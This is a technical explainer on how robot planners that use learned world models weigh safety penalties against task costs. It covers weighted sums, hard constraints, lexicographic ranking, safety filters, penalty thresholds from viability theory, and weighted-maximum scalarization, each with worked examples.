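# Weighting safety costs against task costs in robots that plan with learned models

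## How a learned planner adds safety to its task

A robot that plans with a learned model predicts the results of several sequences of actions and carries out the best one. The learned model, or *world model*, predicts the next state of the robot and its surroundings from the current state and an action. The *planner*, a search procedure, uses these predictions to compute a single number for each sequence, its *cost*, and looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. In the simplest systems, the cost covers only the task and falls as the predicted end of the plan gets closer to the goal. A robot that works near people, stairs or hot stoves also has to avoid harm, so its designers must decide how the planner should account for danger when it compares plans.

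That decision can go wrong in three ways. Designers can give danger too little or too much weight against the task. Their measure of danger can miss the hazard that matters, for instance by counting collisions but not spills. Or the world model can predict the wrong future, so that even a good measure with a good weight is applied to events that will not happen. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a hypothetical case of wrong prediction in which a robot approaches a hidden obstacle, its internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. Changing the weight on danger cannot fix this, because the weight multiplies a predicted danger of zero.

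### The planning loop

A neural network called the encoder turns a camera image into a long list of numbers, a *latent code*. It also turns the goal image, a picture of the finished task, into a code. The planner then proposes many candidate action sequences. For each sequence, the world model predicts the code that would follow the first action, uses that prediction to predict the code after the second action, and so on to the end. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between its final code and the goal code. The robot executes the first action of the sequence with the smallest distance, then takes a new image and plans again. Engineers call this cycle model predictive control.

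*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) uses this loop with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) encoder. JEPAs learn to predict codes instead of pixels, and Yann LeCun proposed them in 2022 along with planners that have built-in costs. The encoder's code has 256 patches of 1,280 numbers each, and the basic cost is the code's average squared difference from the goal code over all 327,680 numbers.

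Replanning matters because prediction errors compound. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the error. Let δ be the largest error the model makes in one step from a true code, and let Λ be the largest factor by which one prediction step can multiply the gap between two codes. After H steps the error is at most δ(Λᴴ − 1)/(Λ − 1) when Λ differs from 1. With Λ = 1.5, the bound is 4.75δ after three steps and about 21δ after six. Planning again from a new image restarts the count of steps H, and how often to do this is a setting. In the paper's simulated robot-arm tasks, the arm carried out three of every six planned blocks of actions before replanning, while in a simpler ball-and-maze task the ball carried out the whole plan.

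### Two sampling searches

There are too many possible action sequences to try them all, so most of these planners sample. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) draws a batch of random sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and keeps the few with the lowest cost. It then refits the distribution's centre and spread to those few and draws again, so the search narrows each round. Terver and colleagues draw 300 sequences, keep the best 10, and repeat for 15 or 30 rounds, so they evaluate 4,500 or 9,000 sequences for each plan.

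*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI), which Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015) derived in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*, adds random perturbations to a current plan. It averages all the resulting samples rather than discarding the worse ones, and gives a sample with cost S a weight proportional to exp(−S/τ). The temperature τ sets how selective the average is. If two samples have costs of 10 and 12, the lower-cost one gets 88% of the weight at τ = 1 but only 55% at τ = 10. The robot executes the first action of the averaged plan and starts the next search from the remainder. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) ran MPPI on a fifth-scale car on a dirt track. They sampled 1,200 futures of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, which takes about 4.8 million queries to the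 vehicle model every second. They write the temperature as λ, which is unrelated to the safety weight λ below. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) points out that MPPI also differs from CEM in adjusting only the centre of its samples, whereas CEM adjusts their spread as well.

Planners can also use gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting a plan in the direction that lowers its cost, because a neural network's output changes smoothly with its input. Terver and colleagues found this competitive on robot-arm tasks where the arm can head straight for the goal, but it failed where the route has to bend. In a task with two rooms and a door, their best model succeeded 79% of the time with CEM and 1% with gradient descent, which got stuck against the wall or at the edge of the image.

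All these searches optimise whatever number the designers supply. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) observes that CEM with a latent distance ranks plans by that distance alone. Two plans that end in the same place therefore rank equally, even if one brushes past a hot pan and the other avoids it.

### The combined cost and a worked example

Designers can bring danger into the loop in four ways: add a weighted danger cost, impose a hard constraint, rank safety above the task, or override the planner with a safety filter. Adding a weighted cost changes the least, because the planner still minimises one number:

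combined cost = task cost + λ × danger cost

The *danger cost* is a non-negative number that rises with a plan's exposure to a specified hazard, and λ is the *safety weight*. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, call the weighted sum the most common way to combine several costs into one.

Suppose a robot has two routes to its goal. Route A is 10 m long with a danger exposure of 4, and route C is 15 m long with an exposure of 0. If the task cost is length and the safety cost is exposure multiplied by a weight λ, the total cost is 10 + 4λ for A and 15 for C. The totals are equal at λ = 1.25, so the planner takes A below that value and C above it. For example, A's total is 14 at λ = 1 and 18 at λ = 2.

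The value 1.25 is in metres per unit of exposure. It is the length of detour the planner will accept to avoid one unit of exposure. If exposure counts seconds spent beside a hot stove, the rate is 1.25 metres per second. Counting exposure in minutes instead moves the switch to λ = 75, and keeping seconds but measuring length in centimetres moves it to λ = 125, even though the routes and the hazard are the same. Readers therefore need to know the scale of both costs to interpret a published value of λ.

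With a weight, whether the robot avoids a hazard also depends on the length of the detour. At λ = 2, the planner accepts up to 8 m of extra travel to avoid an exposure of 4. If the safe route adds more than 8 m, the robot goes past the stove. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports that penalties in MPPI reduce the probability of failure but give no deterministic guarantee. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) makes the same objection to tunable weights in planners that use world models.

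### Constraints, rankings and filters

A *hard constraint* is a condition that a plan must meet to be eligible. If the limit on exposure is 2, route A is ineligible and the robot takes C, even if C is 100 m long. The designer sets the limit in units of danger and no longer has to decide how much extra distance is worth travelling to avoid each unit.

Sampling planners have trouble with such limits. The direct method is to reject every sample that breaks the constraint, but Younger notes that the chance of drawing an acceptable sample falls as the constraint tightens and as the plan gets longer. If each step of a random plan had an independent 90% chance of staying within bounds, 35% of ten-step plans would survive and 4% of thirty-step plans. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) describes two more problems, both specific to averaging. The weights are undefined when no sample is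 acceptable, and an average of acceptable plans can itself be unacceptable. For example, if one plan passes a post on the left and another passes it on the right, their average drives into the post.

Younger instead builds the safety constraint into the search. A network estimates the distance to the nearest violation and subtracts a buffer, and the planner requires the remaining distance to shrink by no more than 5% at each step. A robot with 1 m left beyond the buffer must still have at least 0.95 m after one step and about 0.60 m after ten. The optimiser can use the slope of this condition to push a plan towards safety, whereas rejection can only discard plans after they are sampled. Younger acknowledges that the planner enforces safety in the learned model, which may differ from the real surroundings.

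Ranking, or *lexicographic* planning, puts safety first and uses the task only to break ties. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the common procedure, which solves one optimisation problem for each objective in order of priority and uses each solution to constrain the problems that follow. For the two routes, the planner first finds that the lowest achievable exposure is 0, then picks the shortest route with that exposure, which is C. It needs no limit and no exchange rate. The drawback is that the planner rejects a route with an exposure of 0.001 whenever another has an exposure of 0, however much longer the other route is. Razzaq and colleagues soften this by letting the user choose a tolerance within which two plans count as equally good on the higher-priority cost.

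A *safety filter* checks the planner's actions without changing its cost. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), the filter predicts the state the planner's next action would lead to, samples action sequences from there, and looks for one that keeps the robot safe. If it finds one, the robot executes the planner's action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes an action from a safe sequence it already has. A safety filter protects against a narrower set of events than a danger cost does. A planner that ignores danger would send the robot down route A, and the filter would let it continue as long as a safe way out remained, so it would not prevent exposure that never threatens outright failure.

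### Pareto-optimal plans and the price of a limit

Routes A and C are each better than the other on one cost. A plan is *Pareto-optimal* when no other plan is better on one cost without being worse on another. Both routes are Pareto-optimal, but a third route of 16 m with an exposure of 1 would not be, since C is shorter and safer. Razzaq and colleagues use clearance from obstacles and path length as their example of two competing costs, and call the full set of Pareto-optimal plans the Pareto front.

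Any positive λ gives a Pareto-optimal plan, provided the search finds the minimum. If another plan were at least as good on both costs and better on one, its combined cost would be lower and the planner would have chosen it. λ therefore determines which Pareto-optimal trade-off the robot makes. Being Pareto-optimal does not make a plan safe, since Route A is also Pareto-optimal.

The *Lagrange multiplier* connects weights and limits. It is the rate at which the best achievable task cost would fall if a constraint were slightly relaxed. Economists interpret it as a price. In an example from a University of Toronto tutorial, *6.1.2 Optimization with an equality constraint*, the largest value of x² subject to x = c is c². The multiplier is 2c, which is the rate at which c² grows as c increases.

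With only two routes, raising the exposure limit from 1 to 2 saves no distance, while raising it from 3 to 4 saves 5 m. Suppose instead that the robot can choose from a continuous range of paths between A and C, and that the shortest path with exposure b is 10 + (5/16)(4 − b)² metres long. This gives 15 m at zero exposure and 10 m at an exposure of 4, as before. Under a limit of 2, the best path is 11.25 m, and relaxing the limit slightly would save 1.25 m per unit of exposure. This rate is the multiplier. Tightening the limit to 1 raises it to about 1.9 m per unit. A planner with no limit but a safety weight of λ = 1.25 picks the same path as a planner with a limit of 2. That path's length plus λ times its exposure is 13.75, compared with 15 for both A and C. The match between limit and weight depends here on the curve of length against exposure being bowl-shaped.

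### Why latent codes make scale a problem

The calculations so far relied on a task cost in metres. In a latent planner, the task cost is usually a distance between two codes, which has no physical unit, so the designer sets a safety weight without knowing how much physical distance it trades for safety. Designers already set weights of this kind. In most of their simulated tasks, when the robot senses its own position as well as seeing the goal, Terver and colleagues multiply the distance between position codes by 0.1 and add it to the distance between image codes.

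Changing the encoder can change the scale of the task cost, and with it the effect of a given λ. In one robot-arm task, Terver and colleagues found that relative differences in latent distance to the goal were about ten times smaller with a large encoder than with a small one. If such a change shrank the task-cost gap between routes A and C from 5 to 0.5 while the danger cost stayed the same, the planner would switch from A to C at λ = 0.125 instead of 1.25. A robot with λ fixed at 1 would then take route C instead of route A.

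The rate also varies from place to place within one model, so rescaling the cost once after each change of encoder would not be enough. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that, in the model it studies, straight-line distance between codes reflects real closeness only in a small neighbourhood of the goal. Farther out, the distance has false low points that trap the planner. Replacing it with the length of the shortest path through a network of neighbouring training codes raised success on the most distant goals of a two-room task from 27% to 95%. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) finds that a code can contain a fact that matters to the task, yet its distance to the goal may hardly change when that fact changes.

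One remedy is to train the encoder so that the distance between two codes approximates the number of time steps needed to get from one to the other, as Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) do in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*. Their best version, which lets the distance differ between the two directions of travel, raised success in a simulated maze to 63%, from 54% with a standard JEPA planner. A safety weight added to such a cost would be measured in time steps per unit of exposure, but each unit of distance would represent more time steps when the goal is farther away, because the training discounts later steps. With a discount of 1% per step, a goal 10 steps away counts as 9.6 and a goal 100 steps away as 63. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem for safety by checking constraints outside the latent space. They train one network to recover the robot's motion from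 the predicted codes and another to mark the unsafe regions in the current image, so that each constraint applies to positions and angles.

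## When a large enough penalty makes the best plan safe

In the example of the two routes, any safety weight above 1.25 sends the robot along the safe route C. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a wide class of control problems has a threshold of this kind. Under certain conditions, any penalty on failure above some finite value makes every optimal controller (a rule that picks an action in each state) safe, and as good at the task as any safe controller can be. The paper maximises rewards instead of minimising costs, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. Its penalty p corresponds to the safety weight λ, and its danger cost is 1 at the moment of failure and 0 otherwise.

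### Viable states

A robot's failure can become unavoidable before it happens. Suppose a robot rolls towards a staircase at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop. At 0.8 m from the top step it has not fallen, but no action can prevent the fall. A state is *viable* if some course of action from it avoids failure for ever, and the set of all viable states is the *viability kernel*. A rule that forbids only the failure states would take effect too late, when the robot has no permitted action left.

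The theorem assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, with no randomness. The reward for each step is bounded, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. Failure is absorbing, so a robot that fails never recovers and receives no further reward. The theorem also assumes that a robot outside the kernel must fail within some fixed time T.

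Any system with a finite number of states meets this last condition, but many standard models in continuous time do not. In a common model of walking, the linear inverted pendulum, a robot in certain states would need infinitely many steps to fall. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are useful for control but wrong at the edge of the kernel. They cite calculations in which any walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps.

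### Why leaving never pays

The proof compares a controller that eventually leaves the kernel with one that copies it up to the last viable state and then switches to actions that stay inside. Their rewards are the same until the switch. After that, the unsafe controller must fail within T steps, so its total falls without limit as p rises. The safe controller never incurs the penalty, so p does not affect its total. Once p is large enough, the safe controller has the higher total from every state where the switch can happen, and no controller that leaves the kernel can be optimal. The optimal controllers then differ from other safe controllers only in how well they do the task. Making the penalty larger than necessary does no harm in theory, because no optimal controller incurs it.

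The same comparison gives a crude bound on the penalty needed. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the discount is 0.9, and failure comes at most five steps after the action that leaves the kernel. From that action on, the robot could earn at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, even if it collected the top reward forever. A penalty of p at failure subtracts at least 0.9⁵p after discounting. A safe alternative earns at least 0, so leaving the kernel is worse whenever 0.9⁵p exceeds 10. Any penalty above about 16.9 is therefore enough.

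The paper's own formula gives about 9.8, because it stops counting rewards at failure. It also starts the five steps slightly later, at the first state outside the kernel. By this formula, the threshold rises to about 23 if failure can take ten steps and about 82 if it can take twenty, because discounting shrinks a penalty twenty steps away to 12% of its size. Controllers that discount future rewards more heavily need larger penalties for the same reason. With failure at most five steps away, the threshold is about 7 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 127 at a discount factor of 0.5.

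Massiani and colleagues also describe a case in which the task reward favours failure. A robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while it falls off the edge. From the edge, the walk to the far end takes 5 units of time and the fall takes 1. If values shrink by a factor of 2.72 per unit of time, the robot loses 0.99 by walking or gains 0.63 by falling, and the penalty p on landing counts for 37% of its size. The robot stays on the shelf only if p exceeds (0.99 + 0.63)/0.37, or about 4.4. Discounting five times as fast raises the threshold to about 59. Discounting ten times as slowly also raises it, to 5.4, because losses later in the walk then count for more.

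They conclude that designers should penalise the earliest doomed state they can detect. Penalising the shelf robot at the edge instead of at the floor would lower the threshold from 4.4 to 1.6.

The threshold also depends on how designers write the task reward. For a simulated satellite with a weak thruster and a discount of 0.6, any positive penalty was enough when the only reward was for resting at the target position. A reward of 1 for being near that position at any speed raised the necessary penalty to 111, because the satellite could collect the reward while moving too fast to recover. When the reward was instead lower for high speed and thruster use, the necessary penalty was 136.

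Designers can also penalize every step after failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), which trains controllers on futures that a learned model predicts, proves a similar threshold for this kind of penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, five steps of top reward before failure are worth 4.1, and a penalty of C on every later step subtracts 5.9C, so a penalty of 0.7 per step is enough to outweigh the reward.

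### Hinge and squared-hinge penalties

A penalty on failure jumps from zero for plans that don't fail to at least γᵀp for plans that do. Many danger costs instead grow gradually, for example with the distance a robot strays into a forbidden zone. Whether a finite weight on such a cost is enough to make the best plan safe depends on the shape of the cost near zero.

Suppose a robot has task cost (x − 2)², so its goal is at x = 2 m, but it must not go beyond x = 1 m. Under a hard constraint it stops at 1 m, where moving the limit outwards would reduce the task cost at a rate of 2 per metre. The Lagrange multiplier is therefore 2.

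A *hinge penalty* is proportional to the size of the violation and is zero when there is none. With a hinge penalty of weight w, the planner minimises (x − 2)² + w·max(0, x − 1). For weights up to 2, the minimum is at x = 2 − w/2. The robot stops at 1.5 m when w = 1 and at exactly 1 m for every weight of 2 or more. Engineers call a penalty *exact* when a finite weight reproduces the solution of the constrained problem.

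A *squared-hinge penalty* is proportional to the square of the violation. The planner now minimises (x − 2)² + w·max(0, x − 1)², and the minimum is at x = 1 + 1/(1 + w). The robot overshoots by 10 cm at w = 9, by 1 cm at w = 99 and by 1 mm at w = 999. No finite weight removes the overshoot, because the squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, where the task cost is still falling at a rate of 2 per metre.

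The curved family of paths between routes A and C behaves the same way. Exposure enters their combined cost linearly, so any λ of 2.5 or more reduces the exposure to zero. If the designer squared the exposure, some exposure would remain at every λ.

Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, state the general result for convex problems, in which the costs are bowl-shaped and any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted. A hinge penalty gives the same optimal cost as the hard constraint once its weight reaches the largest Lagrange multiplier. Above that weight, it also gives the same solutions. This still holds with a squared term added to the hinge, and Jerez and colleagues include one to keep their low-precision arithmetic stable. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) applies the condition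 to each constraint separately, so a robot with several limits can have a different weight for each.

Control engineers use such penalties because a push can carry a robot over a limit. If the limit is a hard constraint, no plan then satisfies it, and the solver can't return one. A *soft constraint* permits the violation but penalizes it. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) is the classical source on this method. With an exact penalty, the planner violates the limit only when no plan can satisfy it.

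However, the multiplier changes with the situation. If the goal in the example were at 5 m instead of 2 m, the multiplier would be 8, and a weight of 2 would let the robot go to 4 m. A fixed weight has to exceed the largest multiplier over every state from which the robot might have to plan. Jerez and colleagues write that engineers usually do not know this number and tune the weight by hand.

### Limits of the guarantee

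Massiani and colleagues' theorem concerns controllers that account for the whole future, whereas a planner with a world model predicts only a limited number of steps. If the planner predicts six steps and the robot would fall on the ninth, the predicted danger is zero, so no weight can change the plan. These planners need an extra condition, such as requiring each plan to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe. The world model must also be right about which states are viable, including those at the edge of the kernel.

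Randomness is a more basic problem, because if every movement carries a small chance of a fall, no state is viable in the strict sense. When the disturbances are limited in size, designers can define a viable state as one from which some controller avoids failure under every possible disturbance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this definition. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to the smaller set of states that meet it, but do not prove this.

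If every plan carries some risk of failure, a large penalty can at most make failure as unlikely as possible. Suppose a quick route has a 3% chance of a fall, a slow route has a 1% chance, and the quick route earns 5 more in reward. The robot takes the slow route only if the penalty for a fall exceeds 5/0.02 = 250, and it still has a 1% chance of falling. If the two risks differed by only 0.1 percentage points, the threshold would be 5,000. *ROSARL* (2023) derives a sufficient penalty for settings with random outcomes. That penalty depends partly on this gap, meaning how much the robot's actions can affect whether it ends up in an unsafe state. A designer willing to accept a fixed level of risk has a different problem, which sometimes no penalty can solve.

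One step in the proof can fail for neural networks because it requires the values of viable states to be independent of the values of doomed ones. A network computes both with the same parameters, so training it to lower one can lower the other. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) proves a weaker result. If a safe controller exists and the penalty is large enough, the optimal penalised controller's actions may still break the constraints, but some nearby actions satisfy them and still make progress. A planner can then search for those actions by imposing the constraints explicitly.

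Designers rarely know the threshold, so they may choose an enormous penalty. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) warns that beyond some weight, the optimiser can no longer detect changes in the original cost. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 1,000,000,010 and 1,000,000,015 round to the same number. If all of a planner's sampled paths incur a penalty of a billion, the planner cannot distinguish a path of 10 m from one of 15 m.

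Large squared penalties also slow gradient descent. In the example with the limit at 1 m, the cost curves 1 + w times as sharply beyond the limit as before it, and the step size must be small enough for the sharper side. With the largest stable step size, gradient descent starting from x = 0 takes about 4 steps to reach the limit when w = 9 and about 350 when w = 999.

*Augmented Lagrangian* methods avoid this by keeping the weight moderate and adding a running estimate of the Lagrange multiplier. After each solution, the method raises the estimate in proportion to the remaining violation. With w fixed at 9, the overshoot is 10 cm after the first round, 1 cm after the second and 1 mm after the third. The starting weight still affects the solving time. *Constraint Tuning*, from the documentation for the model predictive control solver GRAMPC, gives an example in which estimating that weight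 from the problem instead of using the default cut the solving time from 343 to 129 milliseconds.

A huge penalty can also discourage robots that learn by trial and error from exploring near a hazard, where the best safe route may lie. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on learning under constraints, adds that large penalty weights make training noisier and can make the resulting controller too cautious. Penalties can still work well in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark in which penalties outperformed specialised methods for constrained learning.

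### Controllers that keep some randomness

Many learning methods keep a controller's actions random by adding a bonus for the *entropy*, or unpredictability, of its choices, weighted by a temperature α. The optimal controller then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/α). Every action has some probability, including those that leave the viability kernel, so no finite penalty makes the controller perfectly safe. MPPI weights its sampled plans by a similar exponential rule, so a plan that fails also has some influence on its average at any finite penalty.

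Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that a large enough penalty holds the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen tolerance δ. Suppose a state has one safe action worth 0 and one unsafe action worth 10 − 0.59p, as in the crude bound above. At α = 1, a tolerance of one in a thousand requires a penalty p of about 29, and one in a million requires about 40. The increase is small because the required penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Raising the temperature α has a larger effect. If the penalty stays at 29 and α rises to 4, the probability of the unsafe action rises from 0.1% to about 15%. Massiani and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated grid with a cliff, where a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty.

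The tolerance applies to each choice, not to the whole job. A robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting unsafely at each choice has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 choices. Designers can avoid this by training with the entropy bonus and then having the robot always take its most probable action. The paper proves that this makes the robot completely safe if the penalty exceeds some finite value, again assuming deterministic dynamics and an exact optimum.

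Training with entropy can also give the robot a margin, which an exact penalty does not. With a hinge penalty, the robot in the earlier example stops exactly at the 1 m limit, where the slightest push takes it over. An entropy bonus favours states with many safe actions, and these tend to lie farther from the hazard. Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum. They rewarded it for leaning towards 40°, an angle its motor was too weak to hold, and penalised it for passing 90°. They trained controllers without disturbances, then had them take their most probable actions under random disturbances of up to half the motor's maximum torque. The controllers avoided failure in 16% of trials when trained at α = 0.1 and in all trials when trained at α = 0.5. However, the pendulum stayed farther from its target angle at the higher setting, and some simulated hopping robots trained at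 high temperatures learned to stand still.

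## Trade-offs that no fixed weight can produce

A high safety weight λ sends the robot along the safe route C and a low one sends it along the short route A, but a designer may want a compromise. Suppose there is also a route B, 13 m long with an exposure of 2.5. B is Pareto-optimal because A has more exposure and C is longer, but no value of λ makes the planner choose it. B's combined cost is 13 + 2.5λ, which is lower than A's only when λ is above 2 and lower than C's only when λ is below 0.8, so B never has the lowest cost of the three.

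A designer who tunes λ by trial and error will see the robot's exposure jump from 4 to 0 as λ passes 1.25, and trying more values near 1.25 will not produce an exposure in between.

### Why a weighted sum misses route B

Each route is a point on a graph of length against exposure. Points with the same combined cost lie on a straight line, and λ sets its slope. Minimising the combined cost means moving this line outwards from the origin until it first touches a route. B lies beyond the segment that joins A and C, as seen from the origin, so the line always touches A or C first. At an exposure of 2.5, the segment is at a length of 11.875 m. A route with that exposure and a length of 11.5 m would lie on the origin's side of the segment, and the planner would choose it for any λ between 1 and 1.4.

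The *convex hull* of a set of points is the region that a rubber band stretched around them would enclose. Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, state that the plans a weighted sum can find are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones on the boundary of this hull. Plans in the middle of a straight stretch of the boundary are a borderline case, because they can only tie with the plans at its ends. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the whole trade-off curve is straight, and a single exceptional weight makes every point on it optimal. Likewise, a route of 11.875 m would tie with A and C at λ = 1.25, so the weighted sum would not favour it over them.

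A fixed weight can also miss a whole curve of plans. Suppose the shortest path with exposure b is 15 − (5/16)b² metres long, so each extra unit of exposure saves more distance than the one before. With exposure limited to 2.5, the best path is 13.05 m long and the Lagrange multiplier is about 1.56. If the designer replaces the limit with a fixed λ of 1.56, that path has a combined cost of 16.95, the highest on the curve, and the planner chooses C, which has a combined cost of 15. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes that weighted sums find only the two ends of a curve with this shape, which makes them risky when the designer does not know the shape in advance.

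Obstacles often put dents in the trade-off curve. Convex problems have no such dents, but an obstacle that the robot can pass on either side makes a problem non-convex, because the average of the two paths runs into the obstacle. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) give an example in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* with only two obstacles between a start and a goal. The robot can pass between them or go around them, and it trades path length against closeness to the nearest obstacle. The weighted sum finds only a small part of the trade-off curve, however finely the designer adjusts the weights.

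Trying many weights can also waste effort even where the curve has no dents. Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, traded the length of a vehicle's path against passenger discomfort and found that evenly spaced weights gave many nearly identical paths. Their algorithm adds weights one at a time, each where the plans found so far could be furthest from optimal. It spreads the plans more evenly, but it still uses a weighted sum, so it cannot find B.

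### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

Wilde and colleagues propose minimising the larger of the two weighted costs instead of their sum. With a weight of 1 on length and 5 on exposure, the three routes compare as follows:

| Route | Length × 1 | Exposure × 5 | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 13 | 12.5 | 25.5 | 13 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The weighted maximum picks B for any weight on exposure between 3.25 and 6. Points with the same weighted maximum form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach into a dent.

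This method is *Pareto-complete*, meaning that for any Pareto-optimal plan, some choice of weights selects it. If both of the plan's costs are positive, the designer can set each weight to 1 divided by the corresponding cost. For B the weights are 1/13 and 1/2.5, so both weighted costs equal 1. A plan whose larger weighted cost is below 1 would have to be both shorter and less exposed than B, and no such plan exists.

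The maximum depends only on the larger weighted cost. At weights of 1 and 5, a new 13 m route with an exposure of 1 would tie with B at 13, although the new route is clearly better. Wilde and colleagues therefore add a very small multiple of the summed costs to break ties.

They compared the two methods on four simulated problems, drawing 200 random sets of weights for each problem. They counted the distinct plans each method found. They also rescaled the costs and measured the largest distance from any point on the trade-off curve to the nearest plan found.

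| Problem | Plans found: sum | Plans found: maximum | Largest gap: sum | Largest gap: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles | 9 | 17 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Car near a human driver | 22 | 29 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Road map, total closeness to obstacles | 11 | 40 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Road map, closest approach to an obstacle | 6 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

These results show that the maximum gives designers more trade-offs to choose from, but they still have to find the weights that produce the one they want. Razzaq and colleagues call the relation between weights and the resulting trade-off opaque, and Wilde and colleagues list the choice of weights as an open problem. With the maximum, the weight on exposure is also no longer an exchange rate in metres per unit of exposure.

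The maximum also depends on where each cost has its zero. If the designer measures only the length beyond the shortest route, A, B and C have excess lengths of 0, 3 and 5 m. The choice under a weighted sum stays the same, but under the maximum with weights of 1 and 5 it changes from B to C. Designers often measure costs from an *ideal point*, the best achievable value of each cost taken separately. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that learn to balance several objectives, reports that a smoothed version of the maximum performed most robustly on strongly dented trade-off curves. The ideal point was not available during learning, so the method used a running estimate.

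Computation is harder on a graph, where the robot moves between fixed points along fixed links. An ordinary shortest-path search keeps only the best path to each point. Suppose one path to a doorway is 5 m long with an exposure of 2, and another is 8 m long with no exposure. With a weight of 1 on length and 5 on exposure, the larger weighted term is 10 for the first path and 8 for the second, so the second looks better. But if the rest of the trip adds 8 m and no exposure, these maxima become 13 and 16, and the first path is better. The search must therefore keep every partial path unless another path to the same point beats it on both length and exposure, and the number of paths it keeps can grow exponentially. Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

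Approximations work well in practice. On graphs of 2,000 points, Wilde and colleagues kept at most 50 partial paths per point and got within 0.1% of the best cost in under 3 seconds. Kalavadia and colleagues repeatedly cut a segment out of a path and reconnect the ends by minimizing a weighted sum of the costs, with new weights each time. This can find paths that a single weighted sum misses, because the trade-off curve for a short segment often has no dent. On a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, with path length, closeness to the stove top and hand height as the costs, their method took 2.7 seconds on average and came within about 1% of the optimum. The exact search took 1,048 seconds.

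Planning with continuous movements avoids this difficulty. The planner can minimise an extra variable t while requiring each weighted cost to be at most t. CEM and MPPI score complete action sequences, so they can directly replace the sum of the weighted costs with their maximum, although they are still not guaranteed to find the best plan.

### When the limit applies to an average

If the robot makes the same trip many times, it can do better than B by switching between A and C. Taking each on half of the trips gives an average length of 12.5 m and an average exposure of 2, both lower than B's. If the designer limits the average exposure to 2.5, the best mixture uses A on 62.5% of trips, for an average length of 11.875 m. This mixture lies on the segment between A and C and is shorter on average than B.

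A fixed λ cannot produce the mixture either. The robot takes the same route on every trip unless λ is exactly 1.25, and at that value every mixture has the same combined cost, including those that break the limit.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which a robot monitors two regions, R1 and R2, from a base R0. At the base, it must move to one of the regions, and in a region, it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. One optimal policy always chooses between the two permitted actions with equal probability, so the robot spends a third of its time in each place.

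The designer could instead reward each step at the base with 1 and each step in the two regions with λ₁ and λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays forever in the region with that weight. If both equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal. No combination of weights singles out a policy that meets the requirements.

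The difficulty remains even though the Lagrange multiplier gives the correct optimal value. In the route example, the lowest combined cost at λ = 1.25 is 15, and subtracting 1.25 × 2.5 for the permitted exposure leaves 11.875 m, exactly the average length of the best mixture of routes. The multiplier weights exposure correctly but doesn't determine how often to take each route. An ordinary planning problem always has an optimal policy without randomness, but a problem with a limit on an average may need a random mixture.

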